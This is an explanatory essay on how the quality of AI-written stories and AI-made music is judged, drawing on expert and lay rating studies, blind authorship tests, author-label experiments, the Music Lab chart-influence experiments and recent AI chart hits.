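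The result comes from two systems that predate today's music generators, ChatGPT 3.5 (2022) and Magenta Studio (2019). Schreiber and colleagues expected rapid progress and called for the test to be repeated. Its design would still be useful because it separates composition from sound. But trained and untrained judges, who already disagree about fiction, may also stop agreeing about music once the systems no longer make mistakes that anyone can hear.

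### Stories by 60 models and 60 people

In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas asked 60 language models and 60 ordinary adults in Britain to write creative stories of at most five sentences. Each story had to use three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", while avoiding the obvious plot. After removing unusable answers, they had 431 stories.

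Two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience served as the experts and scored every story. The non-experts were 96 adults recruited online, and five of them scored each of 273 stories. Three language models also rated stories. The table shows the average creativity scores out of 5.

| Judges | Human stories | Models' stories | Correct guesses about who wrote a story |
|---|---|---|---|
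| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| Language models | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

The two groups of people disagreed by more than a point in opposite directions. The non-experts usually guessed correctly whether a person or a model had written a story, so confusion about authorship alone doesn't explain their ratings. They said they could tell the difference because AI writing was wordy, far-fetched and full of pointless adjectives, while human writing was simpler and more enjoyable. They may have considered elaborate, fantastical writing more creative without liking it more.

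The researchers also looked for measurable features that predicted the scores. Experts gave higher marks to stories whose meaning differed more from the other stories written from the same three words. Non-experts gave those stories lower marks, and favored stories that used a larger number of distinct words. The models' stories were longer and much more alike, and the phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times. But the calculation pooled human and AI stories, so these features may partly reflect whether a human or an AI wrote the story. Any feature typical of AI stories would appear to please non-experts and displease experts.

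The difference in how much the two groups read may matter more than the difference in expertise. The two experts read all 431 stories, while each non-expert read about 14. A reader will find a bustling city or a magical letter less original the thirtieth time it appears than the first. Non-experts might have agreed with the experts if they had read the whole set.

The comparison also averages very small models together with the best models of 2024, and the human writers were amateurs. Chakrabarty and other colleagues had earlier set a harder standard in *Art or Artifice?* (2024), which introduced the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. According to Ismayilzada and colleagues, language models in that study wrote stories from the plots of published fiction, and experts judged them in detail alongside the originals. The models fell well short of the experienced authors.

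### When trained readers changed sides

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, October 2025) reported an experiment in which the experts' preference reversed. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and graduates of leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood.

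Twenty-eight people with MFA training and 516 college-educated members of the public compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They chose which passage was closer to the author's style and which was better written, making 10,920 judgements in all.

At first the models worked only from instructions and examples. The researchers then *fine-tuned* ChatGPT for 30 of the authors, training it further on one author's complete works at a time.

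The study reports its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, its odds of winning are p/(1 − p), and the human passage's odds are (1 − p)/p. Dividing the first by the second gives

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means the AI passage won 74 percent of the time, not 89 percent. The table converts all the ratios into shares. For the fine-tuned model, the shares match the study's estimated win rates.

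| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio | AI chosen | Fine-tuned model: odds ratio | AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| MFA-trained, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The trained readers went from rejecting the AI's writing nearly three times in four to preferring it more often than not. Their new preference on quality is modest, with a margin of error that runs from about 52 to 63 percent.

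Trained readers agreed with each other far more than general readers did. General readers preferred the prompted models' writing 57 percent of the time, and trained readers preferred the fine-tuned model's 58 percent of the time, which an arena would turn into almost the same rating lead. The general readers' kappa was 0.08, so two of them judging the same pair agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The trained readers' kappa was 0.67, so they mostly agreed on which passage was better, and in somewhat more than half of the pairs it was the AI's.

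Fine-tuning seems to have removed habits that trained readers dislike. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, trained readers were less likely to choose those Pangram rated more machine-like, while general readers cared much less. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss of these habits, especially clichés. But the stylistic features they measured account for only about 16 percent of the link between detectability and trained readers' choices, so most of what put those readers off remains unidentified.

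The experiment doesn't show that the model writes better than good novelists, because it compared short imitations in which the human writers weren't using their own voices. The trained readers had also written the human passages, although none of them judged their own. The prompted models are well behind those of late 2026, so the low shares on the left of the table may no longer hold.

### Better perception or shared schooling

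One explanation for why trained and untrained readers disagree is that experts notice more. Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the CAT*, argue that the combined opinion of experts is the most valid judgement of creative work available at any given time, though imperfect. They point out that prize committees work this way and that nobody polls the public to award the Nobel Prize in chemistry. The comparison gives literary judges too much credit, because their judgements, unlike a chemist's claims, can't be tested in a laboratory.

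There is some evidence, though, that experts perceive stories more sharply. They correctly identified who wrote a story 94 percent of the time, against 81 percent for non-experts. Because authorship can be checked, this shows that the experts detected a real difference, but not that the difference makes a story worse.

The other explanation is that experts have learned the same taste. MFA programmes teach students to value some kinds of prose above others, so a panel of graduates may agree because of that training. Hickey's results fit this account, since teachers agreed with theorists and children agreed with other children. Hennessey and colleagues describe an experiment that also fits, in which non-experts studied 16 drawings with experts' scores attached. Their ratings of new drawings then correlated with the experts' at 0.91 on average. If 16 examples can teach a standard, years of workshops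 can too, whether or not the standard is a good one.

Even the two psychology graduates may have judged by the standards of their field. Psychologists often measure creativity by how unusual an answer is, and the graduates favored the stories that were least like the others.

The reversal after fine-tuning fits both explanations. It shows that trained readers were responding to the text rather than to a fixed idea about machines, which is consistent with their noticing faults that other people miss. But fine-tuning also made the prose more like that of prizewinning literary authors, whom a writing programme is likely to teach its students to admire.

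Several experiments could separate the two:

- Point out the clichés to untrained readers and ask them to choose again. If they change their minds, they had missed something. If they see the clichés and still prefer the passage, they have a different taste.
- Recruit experts with unrelated training, such as romance editors, Nigerian novelists and MFA graduates. Perception should bring their verdicts together, and schooling should divide them.
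- Have untrained people read several hundred stories with no teaching and no access to experts' opinions. If they drift towards the experts' ranking, experience alone is enough.
- Test writing students when they enroll and when they graduate, using passages with deliberate errors of continuity as well as passages that differ only in style. A programme that sharpens perception should help them find the errors. One that only passes on a taste should change just their preferences.

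A study of film ratings described in Cseh and Jeffries's review comes closest to the third experiment. Students' ratings correlated strongly with critics', and agreement was highest among the students who had seen the most films. This suggests that experience brings ratings closer to critics', but students who see many films may also read reviews, which could explain some of the agreement.

On present evidence, trained readers notice more than other readers, but nobody has shown that other readers would share their preferences after noticing the same things. A publisher of literary fiction has good reason to rely on an MFA panel, but a company making bedtime stories has good reason to do so only if it also asks some parents.

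### A panel for hire

Most expert studies are small and quickly go out of date. Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings and training data to AI developers, runs an ongoing study called Hemingway-bench. Its judges are experienced writers, including screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors, whom the company selects by their record on its platform. They compare two anonymous answers to the same request, score each one overall, and rate eight aspects, such as coherence, creativity and humour. The first ranking used more than 5,000 comparisons. The requests include business documents and emails to landlords as well as stories, so the overall rating covers more than fiction.

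In a 2026 version of Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* that covers 35 models, Claude Fable 5 leads with 1118 points, ahead of Gemini 3.6 Flash with 1075. On the usual scale, that gap means Claude Fable 5 would win about 56 percent of comparisons between the two. The order below first place is much less certain because the margins of error for the models in third to fourteenth place all overlap with that of the second-place model.

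Surge AI argues that public voters, who judge after a few seconds, reward confident prose and polished formatting and miss faults such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls off a chair. Its professional judges give written reasons, which outsiders can question. One request was for a quiet story, with much left unsaid, about a man who helps a neighbour look for a cat that may not exist. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's version for its subtlety and called Gemini 3 Flash's "cold and shallow". But the winning story ends by stating its moral, that some things are meant only to be looked for, and another professional might have marked it down for that. The company's account of its method doesn't include how often two judges agree, so readers can't tell how unusual such a disagreement would be.

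Surge also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that good evaluation needs professional writers, because it sells their judgements. Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, an investor's profile, describes AI laboratories buying Surge's expert-labelled datasets. Surge AI (2026) says it recruited researchers and organised expert review for a study by Anthropic, whose model tops the writing ranking. Hiding the models' names keeps judges from favouring a customer, but it does not help if a developer has trained its model on ratings from the same pool of writers, since the model could then rank higher by learning what those writers like.

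## Blind tests and author labels

Surge AI's judges and arena voters compare works without knowing which system made each one. In other blind tests, participants compare machine-made and human work, and are asked to identify who made it, rate its quality, or both. Listeners can mistake a dull machine-made jingle for human work, or recognise a lovely song as machine-made from one slurred word. The non-experts in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study usually recognised the models' stories and still rated them higher.

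### Six stories and 1,682 readers

Sydney Sears and the psychologist Deena Skolnick Weisberg, of Villanova University, studied both questions in *Bot or not*, published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. In the first experiment, 1,682 adults (1,498 in an earlier version of the paper) each read one short story. Human authors wrote three of the six stories and ChatGPT wrote the other three on comparable themes, according to *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The researchers told half the readers that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it. Readers then rated the story's quality and how absorbing they found it.

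This design separates the effect of the text from the effect of the label. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) gives the sizes. ChatGPT's stories scored 6 percent higher than the human ones on quality and 8 percent higher on engagement, and believing that the author was human added about 3 percent. If the label was worth the same to both kinds of story, and the average human story labelled as AI counts as 100, the quality ratings look roughly like this:

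| | Labelled AI | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Human story | 100 | 103 |
| ChatGPT story | 106 | 109 |

On these figures, readers would rate a ChatGPT story above a human one even when both carried honest labels.

The experiment gives good evidence about the effect of the label but weak evidence about whether ChatGPT writes better stories than people do. The label result compares readers of the same story, so differences between stories can't explain it, and hundreds of people saw each label. The comparison of authors rests on only three stories by ChatGPT and three by people. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six stories to attribute to ChatGPT, so even if all three of its stories had scored above all three human ones, a random choice would produce that result one time in 20. Another 1,000 readers would measure the quality of these six stories more precisely but wouldn't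 show how other stories by ChatGPT and people compare.

PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes an informal test by the fantasy author Mark Lawrence that has the same weakness. Lawrence posted eight fantasy stories of about 350 words on a blog, some by AI and the rest by award-winning authors, and 964 people voted. On average they rated the AI stories higher. As a group they judged the origin of three stories correctly. Random guessing would get four right on average, and three or fewer in 36 percent of such tests, so the result is consistent with guessing. The voters were also visitors to a fantasy author's blog, who may not read the way other people do.

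### Worse than a coin

Sears and Weisberg tested recognition in two further experiments with 905 other readers. Each read two stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and chose which one they thought a person had written. They were right 39 percent of the time in one experiment and 52 percent in the other. The paper's abstract describes this as no better than chance. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that only four in ten participants could identify the chatbot's stories. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so that figure doesn't show that four in ten people have the skill.

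A score of 39 percent is too low to be explained by guessing. Even if only 200 of the 905 readers took part in that experiment, random answers would score this low less than once in 500 attempts. The readers must have noticed some difference between the stories and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. They may have assumed that people write better than machines, and so labeled the story they preferred as the human one. If they preferred ChatGPT's stories, as readers did in the first experiment, this assumption would have led them to the wrong answer, and the recognition test would have partly measured preference.

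Readers who reported more experience with AI did better, probably because they had seen the patterns in its writing before, but readers who reported expertise in fiction did not. Ismayilzada and colleagues' two experts were far better at spotting AI stories, but they read hundreds of stories. A reader who sees one story by each author has little chance to learn what to look for.

### The 3 percent who can hear the difference

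The most quoted figure for music comes from a survey that the streaming service Deezer commissioned from the polling company Ipsos. DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025), which is typical of the coverage, reports that 97 percent of respondents could not tell AI tracks from human ones.

In October 2025, Ipsos asked 9,000 adults in eight countries to listen to three tracks online and decide whether each was fully AI-generated, according to Deezer's original announcement (2025). Two of them were, and 97 percent of people "failed". All three were rock samples, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

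The announcement doesn't define failure, but the low success rate suggests that a person had to get all three tracks right. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would do this one time in eight, so coin-tossing would have produced about 1,125 successes among the 9,000 people. The survey found about 270. Someone who knew that exactly one track was human and picked it at random would do better than the coin-tosser, succeeding one time in three.

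People don't toss coins, though. Most recordings they have heard in their lives were by musicians, so they may answer "human" unless something sounds wrong. Suppose a listener can't hear any difference and answers "human" four times in five. The chance of getting both AI tracks and the real one right is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032

which is almost exactly the survey's result. Now suppose another listener always recognises real music and catches one AI track in five. This listener has some ability, but the chance of a perfect answer rises only to 0.2 × 0.2 × 1, or 4 percent. The score hardly distinguishes the two. It depends mostly on how readily people suspect a machine.

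Measuring ability requires knowing how often people call AI tracks AI and how often they call real tracks AI. A habit of answering "human" lowers both rates, but the gap between them shows whether people can hear a difference. Deezer published neither rate. Ipsos also used only three clips, and the result might have been different with a newer recording in place of the one from 1970. The survey therefore shows that many people didn't recognise two particular tracks, but it doesn't show that the 3 percent who succeeded were skilled, since some of them must have been lucky. Deezer also has an interest in the finding, because it promotes its own AI music detection software and has applied for two patents on the methods.

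*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-controlled experiment. Listeners heard pairs of songs, one by people and one from Suno, and said which was the AI's. Because they had to choose one, a tendency to assume that music is human-made couldn't lower their scores, and guessing would get 50 percent on average. The Suno songs were made by ordinary users of the service, not by the researchers. Each listener judged some randomly matched pairs and some pairs of similar songs, in random order. The AI song was easier to spot in the similar pairs, where fewer differences in genre, tempo and instruments distracted from the signs of who made each song. Listeners' comments focused on the voices and on technical faults in the sound. Successful listeners may therefore be recognising a synthetic voice, which reveals little about the tune.

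### An audience picks the wrong Bach

The best-known musical case is Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, a program that the American composer David Cope began work on in the 1980s. It writes music in the style of earlier composers. Cope gave it a composer's scores as lists of notes. The program cut the scores into fragments and searched for patterns that recurred in several works, which Cope called signatures. It then joined fragments into a new piece, keeping the signatures intact and choosing each fragment to follow plausibly from the last.

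In October 1997, an audience at the University of Oregon heard the pianist Winifred Kerner play three pieces in the style of Bach. One was by Bach, one was by the computer program EMI, and one was by Steve Larson, who taught music theory at the university. George Johnson reported in *Undiscovered Bach? No, a Computer Wrote It* (*New York Times*, November 1997) that the audience thought EMI's piece was by Bach and Larson's was by the computer.

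One pianist played all three pieces, so the audience could not go by a synthetic sound, just as the oboe in the Hanover test removed differences in recording. But this test used only one piece by each composer, and an audience guessing at random would have picked EMI's piece as the Bach one time in three. EMI also had an advantage over Larson because it worked directly from Bach's phrases, and a piece assembled from them ought to sound like Bach.

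Larson's result is more instructive because the audience decided that a machine had written a piece by a trained musician. If passing for Bach proves that a program composes well, then failing to pass should prove that Larson composes badly, but an audience vote is not enough to show that. The audience was judging likeness to Bach, and a piece can lack that likeness because it is dull or because its composer has original ideas.

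Christopher Ariza developed the general objection in his *Computer Music Journal* article *The Interrogator as Critic* (2009). Researchers often call such listening tests musical Turing tests, after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Ariza argues that the name is wrong. Turing's interrogator can ask anything, follow up a suspicious answer and change the subject, and this open conversation is supposed to give evidence of thought. Ariza describes two weaker tests. In one, the interrogator sends a musical instruction and two hidden composers each reply with music. In the other, which is how the Oregon test worked, the listener only receives finished pieces. Neither allows a conversation in which the interrogator could question the composer's choices. The interrogator becomes a critic, whose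 response to the music can't establish that the system thinks.

Ariza accepts that well-designed surveys can measure how listeners respond, as long as researchers don't take the results as a sign of musical intelligence. His argument also explains why recognition is a poor measure of quality. Like Fréchet Audio Distance, a recognition test favors music that resembles existing work, so a program that invented a beautiful new style would fail.

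Sometimes, however, the job is to imitate. A film about an eighteenth-century court may need new music that passes for music of the period, so it makes sense to test whether an audience takes it for Bach. Recognition tests also help developers find faults. For example, if most listeners mention the voice, developers know they need to improve it.

### What a label does to a story

Experiments on labels hold the work constant and change what people believe about its author. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes one in which researchers swapped the labels on stories by ChatGPT and by people. Readers found ChatGPT's writing nearly as good as the human writing, but they gave poor ratings to stories labeled as AI-written. In the later Villanova experiment, ChatGPT's stories did better than people's, but the AI label still lowered their ratings.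 The penalty seems to have persisted after ChatGPT's writing stopped being worse than people's, although the two experiments used different stories and readers.

The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes how researchers tried to remove the penalty by changing the story's perspective, giving the AI human traits and presenting the work as a collaboration. Nothing reliably helped. Readers who believed that AI was involved found identical text less authentic and enjoyed it less. But a persistent penalty need not be large. At Villanova, it was about half the size of the gap in quality ratings between the two sets of stories. Readers who rate a story lower may also still spend just as much time or money on it.

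Author labels affect how people read a text as well as how much they enjoy it. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), by Haverals and Martin, cites an experiment in which people read the same metaphors under the name of either a famous twentieth-century poet or a computer program. When the metaphors were credited to the poet, people found them more meaningful, read them faster and came up with richer interpretations. The poet was famous as well as human, so an unknown poet's name might have had a smaller effect. But the result suggests that readers put more effort into a text when they expect someone to have meant something by it.

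### Prejudice or part of the work

Il Foglio calls the preference for human authorship an aesthetic prejudice, and there is a strong argument for that view. The words are the same under both labels, so they can't explain the difference in ratings. That difference also varies with opinions unrelated to the story. In the Villanova experiment, people with more favourable attitudes to AI gave higher ratings to stories labelled as AI. If the public came to like AI more over the next five years, the same AI-labelled story would score higher, and a researcher who left the labels on would mistake the change in attitudes for progress in writing. On this view, tests should hide the author, as the arenas do.

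The opposing view is that the author is part of what readers value, so hiding the author discards something that matters. Haverals and Martin point to research finding that readers use what they infer about an author's intentions to interpret a text, and that people understand satire better when they know the writer's purpose. A sentence praising a dictator reads differently once the reader knows that a dissident wrote it. Someone who is moved by a memoir of a child's death, and then learns that the author invented the child, has good reason to think less of the book, even though the prose hasn't changed. Weisberg, who thinks people underestimate AI's abilities as a writer, also argues that writing has purposes beyond the finished text, including self-expression and reflection.

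The two views make different predictions. If readers care about the life and intention behind a work, the label should strongly affect their ratings of a memoir or an elegy and have very little effect on their ratings of an advertising jingle. A general dislike of AI should lower the ratings of all three. The Michigan result is slight evidence for dislike, since changing the story's perspective made no reliable difference, but the test would need works whose value to readers depends on their being true. Researchers could also ask readers to mark contradictions in the plot. If readers mark more contradictions in the same story when it is labeled as AI-written, the label is distorting how they read it, and even someone who cares about authorship should want that corrected.

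The dispute over author labels matters when a machine competes with a person. It hardly matters when one AI system is compared with another, because neither work has a human author and hiding the systems' names removes only the influence of the companies' reputations. A publisher choosing stories for a magazine that names its authors needs to know what readers think when they see the label, while a researcher studying the prose needs readers who can't see it. The Villanova design is useful to both because it separates the effect of the text from that of the label. With sixty stories instead of six, it would also show whether ChatGPT's lead was real.

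Blinding has a limit too, because raters may still guess who made a work. The raters in Hanover knew that some melodies were by AI, and anyone who thought they had spotted one could have marked it down for that reason. Asking people to guess the author after they give their ratings shows how often this might have happened, but not whether the suspicion came before the dislike.

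## Popularity as a measure of quality

Charts count how often people buy or play a song when they are only choosing what to hear, whereas participants in a blind test know they are being studied. Chart positions are public, and a company can't reach number one by learning the tastes of ten judges. The listeners a chart counts also spent their own money or time on a song, often for weeks, while an arena voter may hear half a minute of it once.

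Hume treated lasting popularity as evidence of quality, noting that Homer had pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier and still pleased readers in Paris and London. But readers in Paris knew that the Athenians had admired him, just as people who pick a song from a chart know that others have already picked it. Popularity is good evidence of quality only to the extent that people would have made the same choices without knowing what others had chosen.

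### The Music Lab experiment

Three sociologists built a music website to find out how much such knowledge matters, and ran the same market on it several times. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports two experiments with 14,341 participants, most of them young Americans. The site offered 48 songs by bands that neither a student-radio DJ nor a music editor recognised. Participants chose songs to play from a menu of bands and titles. They had to rate each song they played from one to five stars, and could then download it free.

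In each experiment, Salganik and colleagues assigned a fifth of the participants at random to an independent group, whose members saw only the names. The rest went into eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people, where the menu also showed how many times each song had been downloaded in that world. Every count started at zero. Because the worlds had the same songs and the same kind of listeners, any large difference between them had to come from early choices influencing later ones.

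The first experiment listed the songs in random order, and the second sorted them by downloads. Salganik and Watts's later paper, *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (2009), reports that participants who saw the random order had about a 20 percent chance of playing the then most popular song, compared with 7 percent for a song of average popularity. When the songs were sorted by downloads, the figures were almost 50 percent and 5 percent.

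### Measuring inequality and luck

The researchers measured how unequally the downloads were spread with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. If m is a song's share of all downloads and S is the number of songs, then

G = (sum of |mᵢ − mⱼ| over all i and j) / 2S

Suppose four songs have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the downloads. The differences between the six pairs of songs add up to 1. The formula counts each pair in both orders, so G is 2/8, or 0.25. If one song takes 70 percent and the others 10 percent each, G rises to 0.45. If all four have equal shares, G is 0.

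| | Choosing alone | Eight worlds with download counts |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, random order | 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Second experiment, chart order | 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Showing download counts made the popular songs more popular in every world, and ranking songs by downloads increased the effect. This alone doesn't count against charts, because the counts might have helped people find the best songs. If so, the same songs should have become the hits in every world.

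The second measure, unpredictability, tests this. A song's unpredictability is the difference between its shares in two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds. A song with shares of 2, 5 and 8 percent in three worlds would have differences of 3, 3 and 6 points, which average 4 points. Some difference arises just from who happens to take part. To estimate how much, the researchers split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves.

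In both experiments, worlds with download counts differed from one another more than these halves did. Listing the songs in chart order increased unpredictability by about another 50 percent, although that increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The songs that did best in the independent group never did very badly in any world, and those that did worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

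A simple model shows how two equally good songs can end up with very different download counts. Suppose songs A and B start with one download each, and each new listener downloads one of them with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far. The first listener picks A half the time. A then has two of the three downloads, so the second listener picks A with probability 2/3, and the chance that both pick A is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance that both pick B is also 1/3, as is the chance that they pick different songs. Every possible split remains equally likely however many listeners follow. After many listeners, one song has at least 90 percent of the downloads in about one run in five. If 1,000 listeners ignored the counts and chose at random, each song would nearly always end up with between 45 and 55 percent.

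Music Lab's participants also listened to the songs, so their worlds differed less than this model predicts. But what people liked was still a poor guide to what succeeded. Salganik and Watts imagined having to predict the market shares of all 48 songs in one world of the second experiment. Guessing that every song gets an equal share produces a total error of 0.77. Knowing exactly how the songs did in the independent group reduces the error by only 16 percent, to 0.65.

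### What the independent group measures

The 2006 paper calls a song's share in the independent group its "quality". In 2009 Salganik and Watts preferred "appeal", and noted that the two need not be the same. "Appeal" is the better word because the share measures only what one set of young people liked, even though they chose without influence from each other, as arena voters do when they don't see other people's choices.

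A third experiment, with 2,930 mostly older participants, suggests that a song's success depends heavily on the audience. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by Dante, finished in the bottom half in six of the second experiment's eight worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the third experiment's two worlds. Results from one audience were almost useless for predicting the other. Compared with guessing, predicting a world in the second experiment from one in the third reduced the error by 2 percent, and doing the reverse increased it by 3 percent. Salganik and Watts call these comparisons purely suggestive, but they are a reason not to treat a hit in one country as a forecast for another.

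Averaging over several histories works much better. In the first two experiments, which drew on similar audiences, songs' average ranks over eight worlds in one experiment had a correlation of 0.93 with their average ranks over eight worlds in the other. Real chart positions can't be averaged this way because each song has only one release and one history.

The experiment may exaggerate the role of luck because at least half of the participants played no more than one song, so a good song could easily go unheard. In the third experiment, participants played about seven songs each, and success was more predictable. But Music Lab had no advertising, critics or radio, and Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets.

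### Trying a song and keeping it

In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data and separated the decision to try a song from the decision to download it after trying it. Other people's choices affected which songs participants tried, but did not seem to affect whether they downloaded a song once they were listening to it.

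How often people keep a song after trying it may be a better measure of quality than how often it is played. Salganik and Watts calculated a "batting average" for each song, the share of listens that led to a download, and found that it correlated with the song's average star rating at 0.87 to 0.91. A streaming service could similarly measure the share of first-time listeners who save a track or return to it within a month. An obscure song could then score well with 500 listeners. This would remove much of the advantage of already being famous, but the score would still depend on who chose to listen, since a metal song tried only by metal fans has an audience already inclined to like it.

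### A chart turned upside down

If download counts steer listeners, false counts should too. Salganik and Watts tested this with 12,207 participants in a fourth experiment, published in 2008 as *Leading the Herd Astray*. They let 48 songs build up real download counts and then inverted the ranking in some worlds, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. From then on, the counts grew with actual downloads.

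Most songs that the researchers falsely promoted got more downloads than they otherwise would have, and most that they demoted got fewer. The very best songs, however, climbed back over time. Inverting the chart also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success, and people downloaded less music overall, presumably because the false chart led them to songs they did not enjoy.

Both sides of the argument about charts can cite this result. Promotion can make a mediocre song successful, at least for a while, but it can't easily stop a very good one from succeeding. A long run on a chart is therefore better evidence of quality than a high peak, and being a hit is stronger evidence that a song isn't terrible than that it is better than the song ten places below it.

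### AI songs on the charts

By late 2026, several songs made with AI had become hits. AI did more of the work on some than on others, and the charts count different things.

| Song | AI's part | Highest position | What the chart counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Walk My Walk", Breaking Rust, 2025 | An AI-generated song by a virtual artist | 1, Billboard Country Digital Song Sales | Paid downloads in the United States |
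| "Like a Prayer", a cover, 2026 | Vocals and drums | 2, ARIA's Australian singles chart | Sales and streams in Australia |
| "Rubberz", Fenix Flexin, 2026 | Apparently most or all of the recording | 58 by early August, Billboard Hot 100 | Streams, radio play and sales in the United States |
| "Did You Dream of Being an Adult?", MEOMURU, 2026 | Melody, arrangement and vocals | 1, Melon Top 100 | Use of Melon, a Korean music service |

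The oldest of these successes is the least impressive. According to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026), a song needs only about a thousand sales to appear on the country download chart, because few people still pay for downloads. Each system in Artificial Analysis's song ranking has about three times as many votes as that. A download chart also counts only buyers, so it leaves out people who heard the song and disliked it.

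The Australian hit had a much larger audience. *Australia’s music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*, an Associated Press story carried by Rock 102, reports that it had spent 16 weeks in the top 20 by late August. But the tune is from Madonna's 1989 hit, so the track's success shows that many people will happily listen to AI vocals and drums, and is little evidence of whether AI can compose.

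"Rubberz" had the help of an established name, since Fenix Flexin is a rapper from the Los Angeles group Shoreline Mafia. He and his producer denied that the song was AI-generated. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026) describes the evidence against them, including that a detection tool from the music generator Treblo rated the track "very likely" to be Treblo's work. Stereogum calls it the first AI-generated song to enter the Hot 100 and "genuinely terrible". Music Lab's results can't be used to decide whether the song's chart success or the critic's opinion better reflects its quality, because they concern what listeners liked and not whether they ought to have liked it.

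The Korean ballad is the strongest case for AI composition. The Korea Daily's *AI music* (2026) reports that it held first place for three days in November, ahead of new releases by idol groups with large and devoted followings. Its two producers, who had long written ballads for mainstream singers, designed the lyrics and the overall direction and used AI for the melody, arrangement and vocals. The song first spread as background music for short online videos, which makes it hard to tell how much of its popularity was due to its quality. People may have used the song because it moved them, or because it suited a format that others were already copying.

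### Uploads, false plays and new rules

These hits come from a very large number of attempts. Tate (2026) reports in *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned from entering* that tens of thousands of AI-generated songs are uploaded to streaming platforms each day. At 30,000 a day, that would be about 11 million a year. News Radio KOTA's *Music industry fends off flood of AI music 'stealing' the charts* (2026) gives Deezer's estimate that AI accounts for about 44 percent of "daily downloads". This almost certainly means uploads, because AI songs would fill the charts if listeners chose them that often.

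A few hits among millions of songs are weak evidence of the typical song's quality. The public acts as the missing verifier by picking the best of a vast number of attempts. A system whose average output is poor could still produce an occasional hit, and so could human musicians, most of whose songs also go unheard. A fair comparison between the system and human musicians would need the number of hits per upload for each, with similar promotion.

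Some plays come from programs rather than people. A fraudster can upload thousands of tracks, have programs play them and collect the royalties. In June 2025 Deezer estimated that fully AI-generated tracks received about 0.5 percent of the plays on its service, and that up to 70 percent of those plays were fraudulent. Fraudulent plays won't put a track on a chart if they are spread over thousands of tracks, but they might if they are concentrated on one, and the inverted-ranking experiment suggests that real listeners would then play it too.

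*Dream machine* (2026) attributes much of the success of Breaking Rust, and of an AI track that topped Billboard's Afrobeats chart in May 2026, to automated streaming. Automated streaming can't fully explain Breaking Rust's success, because the chart it topped counts purchases. *Dream machine* also argues that AI acts have hits without becoming stars. That may be true of the performers, but the cover of "Like a Prayer" shows that a recording can stay popular for months without a star.

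Charts are becoming less useful for following AI's progress because the industry has begun to exclude AI music from them. In July 2026 the international federation of record companies said a charting track must be "substantially human made". Australia's new chart rules, in force from the end of August, require that people wrote the song and performed the lead vocal and primary instruments. ArtistDirect reports that the three largest record companies also want charts to require that any AI tools used be licensed and to reject songs linked to streaming fraud. There are commercial and ethical arguments for such rules, but where they apply, the absence of AI songs from a chart will no longer be evidence that people don't want to hear them.

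### The Top 40 forecast

Researchers used the charts as a benchmark for AI well before any of these hits. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led a series of surveys of AI researchers about when machines will reach various milestones. One milestone in the first survey, in 2016, was for an AI system to produce a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, as a complete audio file. The median forecast was a 50% chance within about eleven and a half years, or by the end of 2027.

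*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports that the combined forecasts of 2,778 researchers gave at least a 50 percent chance that by 2028 AI could produce a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician. Whether AI has done this should be judged by blind tests rather than chart positions. In such tests, listeners often fail to recognise AI music.

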